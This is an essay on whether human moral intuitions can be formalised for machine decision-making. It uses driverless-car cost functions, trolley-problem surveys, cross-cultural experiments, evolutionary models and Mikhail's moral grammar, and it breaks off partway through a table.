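# Why human moral, ethical and religious intuitions are difficult to replicate in machine decision-making

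## The argument that moral sense is inherited and cannot be written down

Machine ethics studies how machines that act without constant human control should treat people, and whether anyone can build them to do so. Its most familiar case is the driverless car, which does all the driving itself, at least within a defined area or set of conditions. Some people doubt that such a car can ever have human-like moral judgement. They point out that humans get their sense of right and wrong from a long biological and cultural history, often including religion, and that nobody knows how to turn such an inheritance into rules or formulas.

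The philosopher Patrick Lin devised a driving case that supports this doubt. A tree branch blocks one lane of a two-lane road, nothing is coming the other way, and the lanes are divided by a double yellow line, which drivers may not cross. Most drivers look ahead and steer round the branch without reciting a rule. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) uses the case to show that a car programmed only to obey the law would wait behind the branch until somebody cleared the road. Legislators could add an exception, but it would need definitions of "obstruction" and "safe" that a computer can apply, and a car's sensors can never establish either with certainty. Goodall also describes a driver who edges over the yellow line to give a cyclist more room, which shifts some risk from the cyclist to other people. Goodall considers any such transfer of risk an ethical choice, whether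 or not the driver notices making it.

Set out in steps, the inheritance argument runs like this:

1. Moral behaviour rests on intuitions.
2. These intuitions come from evolution, culture and, for many people, religion.
3. Nobody can fully formalise what people acquire in this way.
4. A machine has only what someone has formalised for it.
5. So a machine lacks human-like moral judgement.

To formalise a judgement, or give it a formal encoding, is to state it as explicit rules, weights or a function that a computer can apply. (A weight is a number that fixes how much one consideration counts against the others.)

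Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) give the closest published version of this argument for cars in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, though they rely more on history and education than on biology. They argue that people deliberate about ethics by drawing on a lifetime of schooling and reflection on what a good life is. They also argue that dignity "is not computable" and that no set of numerical parameters captures a context, because a context includes the past and the future as well as the present scene.

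### Moral, ethical and religious intuitions

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, defined a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or dislike, and without any awareness of having weighed evidence. His best-known illustration is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people who hear it say at once that the siblings did wrong, and then look for reasons. They bring up inbreeding until they remember the contraception, or emotional damage, which the story rules out. Many end up saying that they can't explain why it was wrong but just know that it was.

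That is good evidence for step 1, up to a point. Haidt claims that quick intuition usually produces the judgement and that people usually reason afterwards to defend it. But he allows that people sometimes override a weak intuition by reasoning, and that they change one another's intuitions by talking. He also offered the model as a plausible alternative to older theories, not as established fact. It is therefore defensible to say that moral behaviour rests largely on intuitions, but not that it rests entirely on them.

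Many writers on machine ethics treat "moral" and "ethical" as synonyms. When the two are distinguished, "ethical" tends to refer to standards that a group has thought about and adopted, such as an engineering society's code, and an ethical intuition is a practitioner's trained sense that something breaches them. A religious intuition is a quick judgement that an act honours or offends something sacred. Haidt borrows a scheme from the anthropologist Richard Shweder, which sorts moral goods into an ethic of autonomy (rights, freedom, personal welfare), an ethic of community (loyalty, duty, respect) and an ethic of divinity (piety, purity of body and mind). Religious intuitions belong mostly to the ethic of divinity but overlap heavily with the other two. A believer who sees a driver hit a child and flee has a single reaction that is both moral and religious. Religious and other moral intuitions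 differ over acts without a victim, such as desecration, which a believer may find abhorrent and an unbeliever merely odd. A formula that scores actions by the injuries they cause cannot account for the believer's objection to such acts.

### Why an inherited capacity might still have a formula

Haidt calls moral intuitions "both innate and enculturated". Chimpanzees, which have no language, enforce norms about mating and the handling of infants, so some of the mechanisms behind these intuitions appear to be older than humanity. Haidt suggests that children are also born ready to develop intuitions in all three of Shweder's ethics, and that the surrounding culture sharpens one or two and lets the others fade, much as infants lose the ability to hear speech sounds that their own language doesn't use. Experiments across societies are needed to determine how much each source contributes, but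 the inheritance argument requires only that step 2 be roughly right.

Step 3 does not follow from it. The origin of a capacity and the time it took to form do not determine whether anyone can describe it compactly. Which side of the road to drive on is purely cultural, and a programmer can encode the rule in one line. The eye took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and textbook optics describes how it focuses light. Haidt himself makes the comparison with language, but it weakens the argument. English speakers say "a big red car" and never "a red big car". Most of them could not say why, but linguists have written the rule down.

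So the argument needs a further premise about what moral intuitions are like, and the candidates differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that people cannot state the rules behind their own judgements. The sibling story supports this, but the adjective example shows how little it proves. A stronger premise is uncodifiability, the claim that no finite set of rules captures what a morally good person would judge in every case. Philosophers have argued for it at length, though the legal scholar John Mikhail's attempt to write trolley judgements as rules counts against it. The strongest premise is that no function a computer can run comes close to human judgement, however anyone arrives at the function. The inheritance argument's conclusion needs this strongest premise, but its proponents usually offer evidence for the weakest.

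The trolley problem, a family of imagined cases in which saving several people means killing one, illustrates the difficulty. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) credits this case to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the footbridge case, as described in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the bystander would have to push someone onto the tracks to stop the trolley. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, yet people respond differently to pushing someone than to pulling a lever. A formula that only counts deaths treats the two cases the same, so one meant to follow human responses must also account for how the death comes about. This makes the formula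 harder to write, but does not make it impossible.

Goodall distinguishes articulating what a society values across a wide range of situations from translating those values for a computer, which lacks a person's ability to discern and draw analogies. The two tasks are easy to confuse, and a failure to translate values can look like a failure to articulate them. His example is a car that follows Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. Read literally, the law might stop the car from braking before a collision, because hard braking gives the passengers whiplash. A human driver would know to brake without being told. Charisi and colleagues similarly write that prescriptions are enough for people, but "for machines we need algorithms".

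### How a driverless car decides

The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) names perception, classification, prediction and path planning as the functions that keep a driverless car from hitting pedestrians. Cameras, radar and, on many cars, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. Software picks out the objects and labels them, sometimes wrongly, since it can mistake a shop mannequin or a poster for a person. It then estimates where each road user will go next. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, generates several possible paths. In the classic design, it scores each path with a cost function and picks the one with the lowest score.

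The branch in the road makes a small worked example. Suppose a programmer writes

*C* = 100*R* + 5*L* + 10*D*

where *R* is the estimated collision risk on a scale from 0 to 1, *L* is 1 if the path crosses the double line and 0 if it doesn't, and *D* is 1 if the car stays stuck and 0 if it gets through. (The numbers are invented.) Waiting behind the branch costs 10. With a clear view of an empty road, *R* for going round might be 0.01, so crossing costs 1 + 5 = 6 and the car goes. If a bend hides the oncoming lane and *R* rises to 0.2, crossing costs 25 and the car waits. So far the formula does what a sensible driver does. Now let a more law-abiding programmer raise the weight on the line from 5 to 50. Crossing the empty road costs 51, and the car waits behind the branch indefinitely.

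This choice involves both of Goodall's jobs. Choosing between 5 and 50 requires a judgement about how much a traffic rule matters when nobody is in danger, and producing a trustworthy *R* from noisy sensors is a translation problem. A simple formula can also have effects its programmer never intended. Goodall considers a car that minimises total damage and has to hit one of two other vehicles. It picks the one with the better safety rating, which penalises whoever bought the safer car. By the same logic, a formula based on the cost of damage would steer the car towards a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without.

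The difficulty of writing down human values has pushed the self-driving industry away from handwritten rules. In an October 2025 post reproduced by the blog qwagrox, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, described a car that must either drive through a large puddle or move briefly into an oncoming lane that is visibly empty. He wrote that the trade-off is straightforward for a person looking at the scene but hard to express in traditional programming logic. "Codifying human values is incredibly difficult", he wrote. "It is easier to learn them from data." Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him calling such moments "mini-trolley problems". The robotaxi company Waymo has come to a similar view. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that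 nobody can simply list the variables that make a good driver.

These remarks support much of step 3, at least for rules that people write by hand, but they contradict step 4. Understanding AI explains that a neural network is trained on recorded road situations by predicting what the driver did. A correct prediction reinforces the settings that produced it, and a wrong one changes them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a further stage in simulation, where the software receives rewards and penalties for its actions. Engineers write the training procedure, but the finished car may avoid a large puddle when the other lane is visibly empty without anyone having written that rule.

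Step 4 therefore has to become, roughly, the claim that a machine has only what someone wrote into it or what training drew out of its examples. The conclusion now follows only with the added claim that the examples leave out something that moral judgement requires. A defender cannot save the old wording by calling a trained network a very long formalisation. That description is accurate, since the network is a function that a computer can apply, but it turns step 3 into a testable prediction that no such network will match human judgement.

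Evans and colleagues recognise the problem and extend their argument to learning systems. They say that training produces statistical models that capture correlations but no meaning, so a machine learns nothing about what a cat is from a picture labelled "cat". Even if they are right, a car that grasps no meaning might still give cyclists room and go round branches. The objection is therefore about how a machine reaches its decisions, and it does not show that those decisions would be wrong.

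Self-driving cars on the road mix the two methods. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) praises large models that learn what is relevant from data "rather than brittle human priors". It also describes a separate layer that checks every proposed path against hard physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Alongside the fast driving software, Waymo runs a slower model, trained with Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. In the company's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead. The lanes may be physically clear, so a check for obstacles finds nothing wrong, but the slower model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. A human driver would do the same without consulting a rule. Waymo is describing its own product, and it doesn't report how often the model interprets such scenes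 correctly.

### Matching, judging and copying

"Can a machine have human-like moral judgement?" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the machine can match human verdicts, whether it judges as people do, and whether it should copy them.

Matching human judgements is the easiest to test, because researchers can show people and a machine the same cases and count how often they agree. Much of the research on language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language) has worked this way. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, worry that agreement is too weak a test for systems that will give moral advice or act on their own. Researchers now distinguish moral performance from moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains performance as producing morally acceptable outputs, and competence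 as the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. A car's speed limiter, for example, performs well with no competence at all. Some researchers think the pessimism about models' competence goes further than the evidence supports. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that several studies marked models down because of flaws in the human-written marking schemes.

It is hard to test whether a machine judges as people do by comparing its reasons with theirs because, if Haidt is right, most of the reasons people give are constructed after the judgement and did not cause it. A machine that produced a verdict first and a justification later would resemble the people in the sibling study fairly closely, yet it would fail a test of competence that requires the right reasons. Waymo's description of its software as "thinking fast and slow", a phrase from the psychology of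 human judgement, doesn't help much either. It refers to how quickly each part of the system responds and doesn't show whether anything in the car weighs one person's safety against another's as a driver would.

The inheritance argument also tacitly assumes that a machine is worse for lacking human intuitions. Haidt cautions that a theory of how people make moral judgments is no guide to how they ought to make them, and he cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often bring about bad results in public policy.

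John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at the University of York, accepts the argument's conclusion but rejects that assumption. Writing in The Conversation about a large international survey of crash choices, he gives three reasons why a car should not choose whom to kill. Moral judgement would take general AI, by which he means AI with the full range of human abilities, including conversing, enjoying music, finding things funny and judging right from wrong, whereas cars run on narrow AI built for one task. No human driver has time for moral reflection just before a crash, so asking it of a car sets a standard that people don't meet. And even if engineers could build such a car, he thinks society should not allow it, because survey preferences should not determine the value of a life. He would have cars avoid crashes where possible and otherwise reduce their speed before impact.

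His first reason is weaker now, because a car that carries a model trained with Gemini to interpret burning vehicles and police hand signals no longer fits neatly on the narrow side of his line, though this doesn't prove that it makes moral judgements. His point about time is sound for the last half-second, but it doesn't apply to passing a cyclist. Drivers decide how much room to leave well before anything goes wrong, and the people who set a planner's weights have months to think about it.

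Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, argued in 2017 that cars need no ethics of their own. They held that machines lack what a moral agent needs, including self-awareness and a motive to act well. Letting cars learn from drivers would not fix this, because drivers speed, tailgate and lose their tempers, and the cars would learn what is common instead of what is right. In their view this matters little, because society never left most of these choices to individual drivers. Legislatures and courts have already set rules on speeding and tailgating, and a car only has to obey them. They proposed an "ethics bot" for choices the law leaves open. This program would infer an owner's values from the owner's past conduct and pass them to the car, much as a smart thermostat learns over a week how warm a household likes its rooms. Crashes that force a choice of victim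 are very rare (they cite 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013, from crashes of every kind), and they would have the car choose at random in those cases, with insurance compensating the victims.

The weak point in this argument is the law's vagueness, which Goodall had raised three years earlier with the branch example. The Etzionis grant that some traffic rules are loose, but they answer that programmers can make the car stricter than a person would be. At a yield sign, for example, it would always wait until other cars are at least five car lengths away. That works there, but the same strictness keeps a car stuck behind a branch. Leaving a fatal choice to chance is also a moral position, since it gives everyone in the car's path an equal claim to survive, and an engineer has to program it into the car.

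Evans and colleagues imagine a machine that hands out coffee unprompted, and observers who discover that it serves young men and never old women. Although the machine has no notion of age or sex, the women still have a complaint, and somebody has to put limits into the program. The researchers hold that dignity cannot be computed, yet they propose software for cars that would weigh the competing claims of passengers, pedestrians and other road users to safety and calculate whose should prevail, with settings for different moral outlooks.

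## Experiments in many societies: where moral intuitions come from

An animal that gives up food or safety for another should leave fewer offspring than one that doesn't. Step 2 of the inheritance argument, which traces moral intuitions to evolution and culture, therefore needs an explanation of how natural selection could favour anything like a moral feeling. Biologists have several explanations, and the main ones can be written as short inequalities.

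Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help them can spread through the copies they carry. The biologist William Hamilton showed in the 1960s that such a gene spreads when

*rB* > *C*

where *C* is what the help costs the helper, *B* is what the relative gains (both counted in expected offspring) and *r* is how closely the two are related, which is 1/2 for full siblings. Helping a sister pays, in this sense, if she gains more than twice what the helper loses. Biologists call this kin selection.

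Unrelated animals can gain from reciprocity. Suppose that when one animal helps another, the giver loses *c* and the receiver gains *b*, and that after each meeting the two meet again with probability *w*. Partners who always help each other each gain *b* − *c* per meeting, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) on average over the whole relationship. A cheat gains *b* once, and then the partner stops helping. Helping therefore yields more than cheating when *w* > *c*/*b*. If the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, the chance of meeting again has to be above one in three. The same reasoning applies to people who never meet twice but have reputations. In simple models, *w* becomes the chance that the next person has heard how one treated the last.

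People don't have to do these calculations. A woman who loves her children, resents cheats and feels ashamed when her neighbours catch her cheating will behave roughly as if she had done them. This is the usual explanation of why natural selection would produce moral feelings.

### Shared rules and different rankings

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used this kind of mathematics to predict that people in every society would call seven kinds of cooperative behaviour good. They derived the seven from game theory and evolutionary biology: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours (and injuries), being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting what others already possess. To test the prediction, they took 60 societies from a large archive of ethnographies, chosen to limit how much the societies had borrowed from one another.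 They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and coded whether each one showed approval or disapproval of the seven behaviours. Of the resulting 962 observations, 961 were approving. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance.

The score is less impressive than it looks. The coders could count the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, which makes disapproval hard to find. Coverage was also uneven, with approval of respecting property found in 54 societies but approval of dividing disputed goods fairly in only nine. The researchers attributed much of this unevenness to ethnographers having written about other things. Still, the sources span three centuries, and an anthropologist visiting a society that despised courage or condemned people for feeding their relatives would probably have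 recorded it.

In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people also moralise many things that have little to do with cooperation, such as the treatment of corpses and private sexual acts. Someone outraged by a man having sex with a pig is not objecting to a failure to cooperate. Haidt's sibling story is another example. The cooperative account therefore covers part of morality, perhaps a large part, but leaves out much of what Shweder called the ethic of divinity.

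Curry and colleagues concede a limit that matters more to anyone who wants to encode morality. They could record that a society valued family and group, but not how strongly, or which came first when the two conflicted. They had the impression that some societies put family before group while others did the reverse, and that some insisted on revenge while others gave it up to keep the peace. In a planner's cost function, the terms might be the same everywhere while the weights differ. Without weights, the seven terms can't settle cases where two of them conflict, which are the cases people find hard.

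Trolley cases show a similar pattern. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website better known for its survey of driverless-car crashes. Visitors judged the Switch and Footbridge cases and a third called Loop, in which the side track curves back towards the five, so the diverted trolley stops only because it hits the one worker standing there. Averaged over countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied, and people in China and Japan accepted sacrifice much less often than people in the United States.

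Awad and colleagues link each country's acceptance of sacrifice to relational mobility, meaning how easily people there can make new friends and drop old ones. Across the countries with data, the two correlated at 0.67 in Switch and 0.64 in Footbridge. They explain the link by reputation. Earlier experiments had found that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person to save five, and losing a friend's trust matters more where friends are hard to replace. But researchers had shown this distrust only in Western countries, which leaves a gap in the explanation. Awad and colleagues also admit that one could have predicted the reverse, since people who can easily change partners compete harder to look trustworthy.

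The constant order is the stronger finding, and the researchers take it as a sign of basic mental processes rather than local custom. But all their volunteers had come across a viral website that originated in English, which they used in one of ten languages, and about a third of them were young, college-educated men. They therefore had much in common besides human nature, and this might also help explain the constant order.

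None of them lived in a small-scale society of foragers or herders, where a universal pattern would face its hardest test.

### Norms that nobody designed

Cultural evolution, the change of norms and beliefs over generations as people copy, teach, enforce and drop them, could explain why rankings differ. Some of the best evidence comes from games played for money. *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports on Ultimatum Games played by 564 pairs of people in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. One player receives a sum worth at least a day's wages and offers part of it to a second, anonymous player. If the second accepts, they split the money as proposed; if not, both get nothing. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any offer, and the first, expecting this, would offer next to nothing.

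People did not play that way in any of the societies. University students offer 40 to 45% on average wherever researchers test them, but average offers in the small-scale societies ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Refusals varied just as much. Over three-quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30%, and the responders turned down only one. Hadza foragers in Tanzania refused 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half. This makes sense under a norm in their villages, drawn up by no legislator or philosopher, that accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt and lowers the receiver's standing.

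Several groups recognised their own institutions in the experiments. The Orma of Kenya played a related game in which each person can pay into a common pot. They named it after the *harambee*, the collection their households make for a new road or school, and gave 58% of their money on average. In Lamalera, where a designated person cuts each whale into fixed shares, most proposers split the money equally.

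Genes are an unlikely explanation for these differences. In Ecuador the Achuar and Quichua live side by side and intermarry, yet Achuar proposers offered 43% and Quichua proposers 25%, even though the researchers paired players from the two groups at random. The procedure does not explain much either, since students in Los Angeles offered 48% when Henrich ran the Machiguenga version with them. Two features of a society accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers: how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperating outside the family, and how integrated people are into markets and larger communities. The measures are rough, because the field researchers ranked the societies on most of these features by standing in a line and swapping places until they agreed on the order. The data also cannot show the direction of causation.

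Culture also influences the judgement that deliberate harm is worse than accidental harm, which many psychologists had thought universal. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told short stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa. In the stories, a character struck someone, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the act was deliberate, or the character had a motive for it; in others it was an accident, or the character had reason not to do it. Listeners rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the character's reputation.

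On average, intent multiplied by five the odds of a judgement one point harsher. The factor was 20 for theft but only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intent mattered most in the two Western communities and made no significant overall difference among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the Western emphasis on intention may be a product of cultural evolution in the last few thousand years. Anthropologists have described norms in parts of the Pacific, including Yasawa, against speculating about other people's reasons. Yet Yasawans, like nearly everyone in the study, excused a man who hit an attacker in self-defence, or who hit someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Listeners in no society excused a man on the grounds that he sincerely believed hitting weak people was good for them.

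The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, complained of "many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses" in this work. One weakness is the small number of listeners per story. The stories came in sixteen versions and each listener heard four, so a typical society supplied about eight listeners per version. The pooled responses are enough to show that societies differ, but they are weak support for any claim about how Yasawans judge a poisoned well.

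### Gods who watch and punish

Religion might be one of the norms that cultural evolution added, and it might help large numbers of strangers cooperate. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Moralistic Gods, Supernatural Punishment and the Expansion of Human Sociality* (2016) with 591 people in eight communities, from Siberia to Vanuatu, whose religions included Christianity, Hinduism, Buddhism, animism and ancestor worship. Each player privately chose one of two cups, then rolled a die with two colours. The colour determined whether the player should put a coin in the chosen cup or the other one. One cup could belong to the player and the other to a distant stranger of the same religion. Nobody else knew which cup the player had chosen, so nobody could detect cheating on a single roll, but a lopsided total over 30 coins would hint at it.

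Players put more coins in a distant believer's cup the more they believed that their god knew people's thoughts and punished wrongdoing. This held whether the other cup belonged to the player or to a local believer. The result is a correlation, so people who are already fair-minded may be more inclined to imagine such a god. The distant believers also all shared the player's religion, so the result does not show how far the fairness extends to people outside it.

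It is harder to tell whether gods of this kind helped large societies to form or appeared only after those societies existed. In 2019 a team led by Harvey Whitehouse and Patrick Savage reported in *Nature*, using records of 414 societies over 10,000 years, that moralising gods came after large societies. Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that the team had treated missing information about a society's gods as evidence that it had no moralising ones, and that more than half of the entries were missing. When Beheim's group handled the gaps differently, moralising gods came first, although the group doubted that the data could support a firm conclusion either way. Whitehouse and Savage's team retracted the paper in 2021 and later published a revised analysis in which large societies again came first.

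For the inheritance argument, when large societies and gods who police the treatment of strangers appeared matters more than which came first. Large societies are only thousands of years old. If the gods date from the same period, the intuitions that go with them are mostly cultural, and people have to teach them to each new generation.

### How children come to judge

Children do more than absorb what adults teach. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) cites studies in several cultures in which three- and four-year-olds question an authority figure's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason. A child who had only memorised the local rules would have no grounds to object. Children of this age also share out winnings to correct an unfair division.

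Railton proposes that children learn morality much as they learn everything else. Infants form expectations and revise them when they prove wrong. By nine months they can infer a person's goal from their behaviour, and by about a year they have begun to tell deliberate acts from accidents. In their second year they will help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without encouragement or reward. On this view, children learn to recognise who is hurt, who is reliable and who got less than their share through the same general process that teaches them how objects and people behave. Brain imaging fits this idea, since moral judgement draws on a network also used for memory, imagining the future and working out what others think, though Railton considers this evidence too early to be definitive.

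A three-year-old's behaviour cannot by itself show whether it is learned or instinctive, because a child of that age has already learned a great deal, and an inborn dislike of harm would look much the same. Culture continues to influence children for years afterwards. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which American second graders play money games rather selfishly and become fairer over the next decade or more. In other experiments, children who watched an adult give generously or selfishly did the same, and the effect was still present months later.

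Railton concludes that part of what people inherit is an ability to learn from other people, and that much of the content of their moral intuitions comes from experience that a machine might also have. Linguists once argued that children must be born with a grammar because they hear too little speech to work one out, but computer systems with fairly general learning methods later picked up grammatical structure from large bodies of text. Railton thinks artificial systems could pick up morally relevant structure in a similar way, without human feelings, as long as they modelled people's goals and gave those goals weight in their decisions.

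The last condition is the difficult one, because learning to predict people doesn't bring any concern for them, and a good model of someone's goals is equally useful for cheating them. A child learns among people she depends on, who respond to how she treats them. Railton grants that manipulative people can prosper individually, but he argues that no community of them could build up shared knowledge as well as a cooperative one can. This is a reason for designers to want machines that care about others' goals, but not evidence that training will produce them.

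### A long history can have a short model

A trait with a long history can still have a short description, as the eye does, and this is the main reply to the inheritance argument. Evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through a population when successful ones leave more copies, strengthens the reply by modelling the history itself. The favours described earlier are enough for an example. Let a favour cost 1 and be worth 3, and let the chance of another meeting be 1/2, so that partners meet twice on average. Two reciprocators then earn 4 each. A cheat who meets a reciprocator earns 3 and leaves the reciprocator with −1, and two cheats earn nothing. If a fraction *p* of the population reciprocates, the average earnings are

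reciprocators: 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1

cheats: 3*p*

Reciprocators do better when their share of the population, *p*, is above 1/2. If people tend to copy whoever is doing well, a population that starts just above 1/2 ends up honest, and one that starts just below it ends up full of cheats. Two villages with the same human nature and the same payoffs can therefore settle on opposite customs because they started with different shares of reciprocators. Two lines of algebra are enough to derive this dependence on history, which is supposed to put morality beyond formulas.

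The computer scientist Pereira, in *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, describes richer versions. His research group runs populations of programs that follow different strategies and copy more successful neighbours with some probability, then tests which mental abilities help cooperation survive. He concludes that moral rules are mechanisms, and if people understand them well enough, "they may also be exported to machines".

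Evolutionary game theory leaves open whether anyone can write down people's moral judgements. Its models explain why a disposition spreads, but not how much room a car should leave a cyclist. The fifteen-society data also predict the behaviour of groups far better than that of individuals. A proposer's group accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, and age, sex, schooling and wealth did not consistently explain any more of it.

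### Whether inherited intuitions deserve trust

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene doubts that a machine should always copy human intuitions, even if it could do so perfectly. His *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional reactions, shaped by genes, culture and personal experience, and they work well on the kinds of problem that shaped them. On an unfamiliar problem, Greene argues, it would take a miracle for them to be reliable, so people should switch to deliberate reasoning. He thinks the footbridge case shows an automatic setting going wrong. In an experiment his group published in 2009, 31% of people approved of pushing the man to his death but 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch, though few would defend physical contact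 as a reason for letting four more people die.

Deciding in advance how a whole fleet of cars will behave in a crash is a very unfamiliar moral problem. Greene's argument is therefore a reason not to copy people's gut reactions to it. The argument is a much weaker reason not to copy how a good driver passes a cyclist, because people have plenty of experience and feedback in doing that.

The philosopher Selim Berker had objected to an earlier version of the argument in 2009. He pointed out that no experiment can show that physical contact is morally irrelevant, because that judgement is itself an intuition. So is the belief that five deaths are worse than one. Railton adds that the brain regions that produce quick emotional responses also learn from experience and compare options, so a fast reaction need not be an outdated one. Awad and colleagues cite data suggesting that acceptance of the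 sacrifice in the footbridge case has risen over recent decades, to roughly half of people born after 1990, although about three-quarters of Railton's students at Michigan still say that one should not push. A modest version of Greene's advice withstands these objections. The less feedback people have had on a type of problem, the less their first reaction to it should count.

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) presents a more general challenge to moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. Natural selection pushed people towards certain values, such as caring more for their own children than for strangers, and a realist has to explain how that pressure relates to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, human values could match the truth only by luck. A realist could reply that selection favoured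 ancestors who could detect moral truths, but that is a poor scientific hypothesis, because parents who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not any such truths existed. Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things.

David Enoch, a realist, answered in 2010 that if survival is at least somewhat good, then selection, by favouring values that promote survival, will have pushed people towards roughly correct values. The match then requires neither luck nor an ability to detect moral truths. Critics reply that Enoch assumes one moral truth in order to defend the rest. He does, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify trusting a basic human faculty without relying on it somewhere. Railton makes the same point about infants, who could never check their eyesight without first trusting their eyes. Enoch's answer gives realists a way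 to keep their view, but it would not reassure anyone who already doubted that survival is good.

Street's conclusion undermines inherited intuitions less than it first appears to. If value depends on the attitudes of the people who value things, then evolution and culture supplied the attitudes from which people have to reason, and did not distort their view of an independent moral truth, since there was none. But those attitudes differ between people. A listener in Los Angeles and one in Yasawa may disagree about how far an accident excuses a man who poisons a well, and each may be right by their own standards. An engineer who wants to copy human intuitions therefore has to decide whose intuitions to copy.

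## Mikhail's moral grammar: trolley judgements written as rules

An engineer who has decided whose intuitions to copy still has to get them into a machine, and according to the inheritance argument, nobody can do this by writing them down. The legal scholar John Mikhail has tried to write down one family of intuitions, those about trolley problems. In his theory, people judge these problems by unconsciously applying a handful of rules close to ones that lawyers use.

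### Rules that people follow but cannot state

Mikhail models moral judgement on grammar. Speakers follow grammatical rules that few of them could state, such as the one that puts "big" before "red" in "a big red car". They apply such rules even to words they have never been taught. Asked for the plural of "wug", a made-up noun, they add the z sound of "dogs", not the s sound of "cats". The ending is an s sound after consonants made without the voice, such as p, t and k, and a z sound after consonants made with it, such as b, d and g. Speakers must know this rule in some form, and philosophers call such knowledge tacit.

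The linguist Noam Chomsky built a theory of language on facts of this kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, he held that people are born with the basic structure of grammar and that culture determines the rest, which is why languages differ so much. Mikhail took up the philosopher John Rawls's idea that moral judgement might be similar, with people analysing actions as automatically as they analyse sentences.

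Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) rests on two arguments. People can judge endlessly many cases they have never met, so their minds must contain something that generates verdicts, not just a stored list of them. Children also draw moral distinctions that nobody seems to have taught them, so part of this ability is probably innate. Railton's point that computers have picked up grammar from text has weakened the second argument. But engineers can ignore that dispute, because they can program a learned rule as easily as an innate one.

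Mikhail also borrows a distinction from David Marr, who studied vision, between what a system computes and how its parts carry out the computation. Mikhail's rules describe what is computed, which can be done without knowing how. A machine that ran them might reach human verdicts by a process quite unlike the human one, so matching people's verdicts would not show that it judges as they do.

### From a story to a verdict

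The procedure has two stages. The first turns a story into a diagram of what the agent does, using what Mikhail calls conversion rules:

1. Put the events in order of time.
2. Work out which event causes which.
3. Mark the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing one is good.
4. Decide what the agent intends. Unless the story suggests otherwise, assume that the agent wants the good effect and not the bad one.
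5. Label anything that a lawyer would call battery or homicide.

Battery here means, roughly, purposely or knowingly causing harmful contact with someone who hasn't consented to it. In the finished diagram, every event belongs to the agent's end (what the agent is trying to achieve), the means or the side effects. Lawyers sort events this way in many fields, including the laws of war, physician-assisted suicide and negligence (Mikhail, 2017, in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*).

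The second stage applies the rules. An act is permissible unless a rule forbids it, and the rules forbid battery and homicide. The principle of double effect makes an exception when the battery or homicide is neither the agent's end nor a means to it, the good effects outweigh the bad ones, and the agent has no better option. The principle goes back to Thomas Aquinas and was Catholic doctrine for centuries before Foot's 1967 trolley paper brought it into mainstream philosophy.

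Mikhail's diagrams of the two standard cases come out like this:

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| End | Keeping the train from killing five men | Keeping the train from killing five men |
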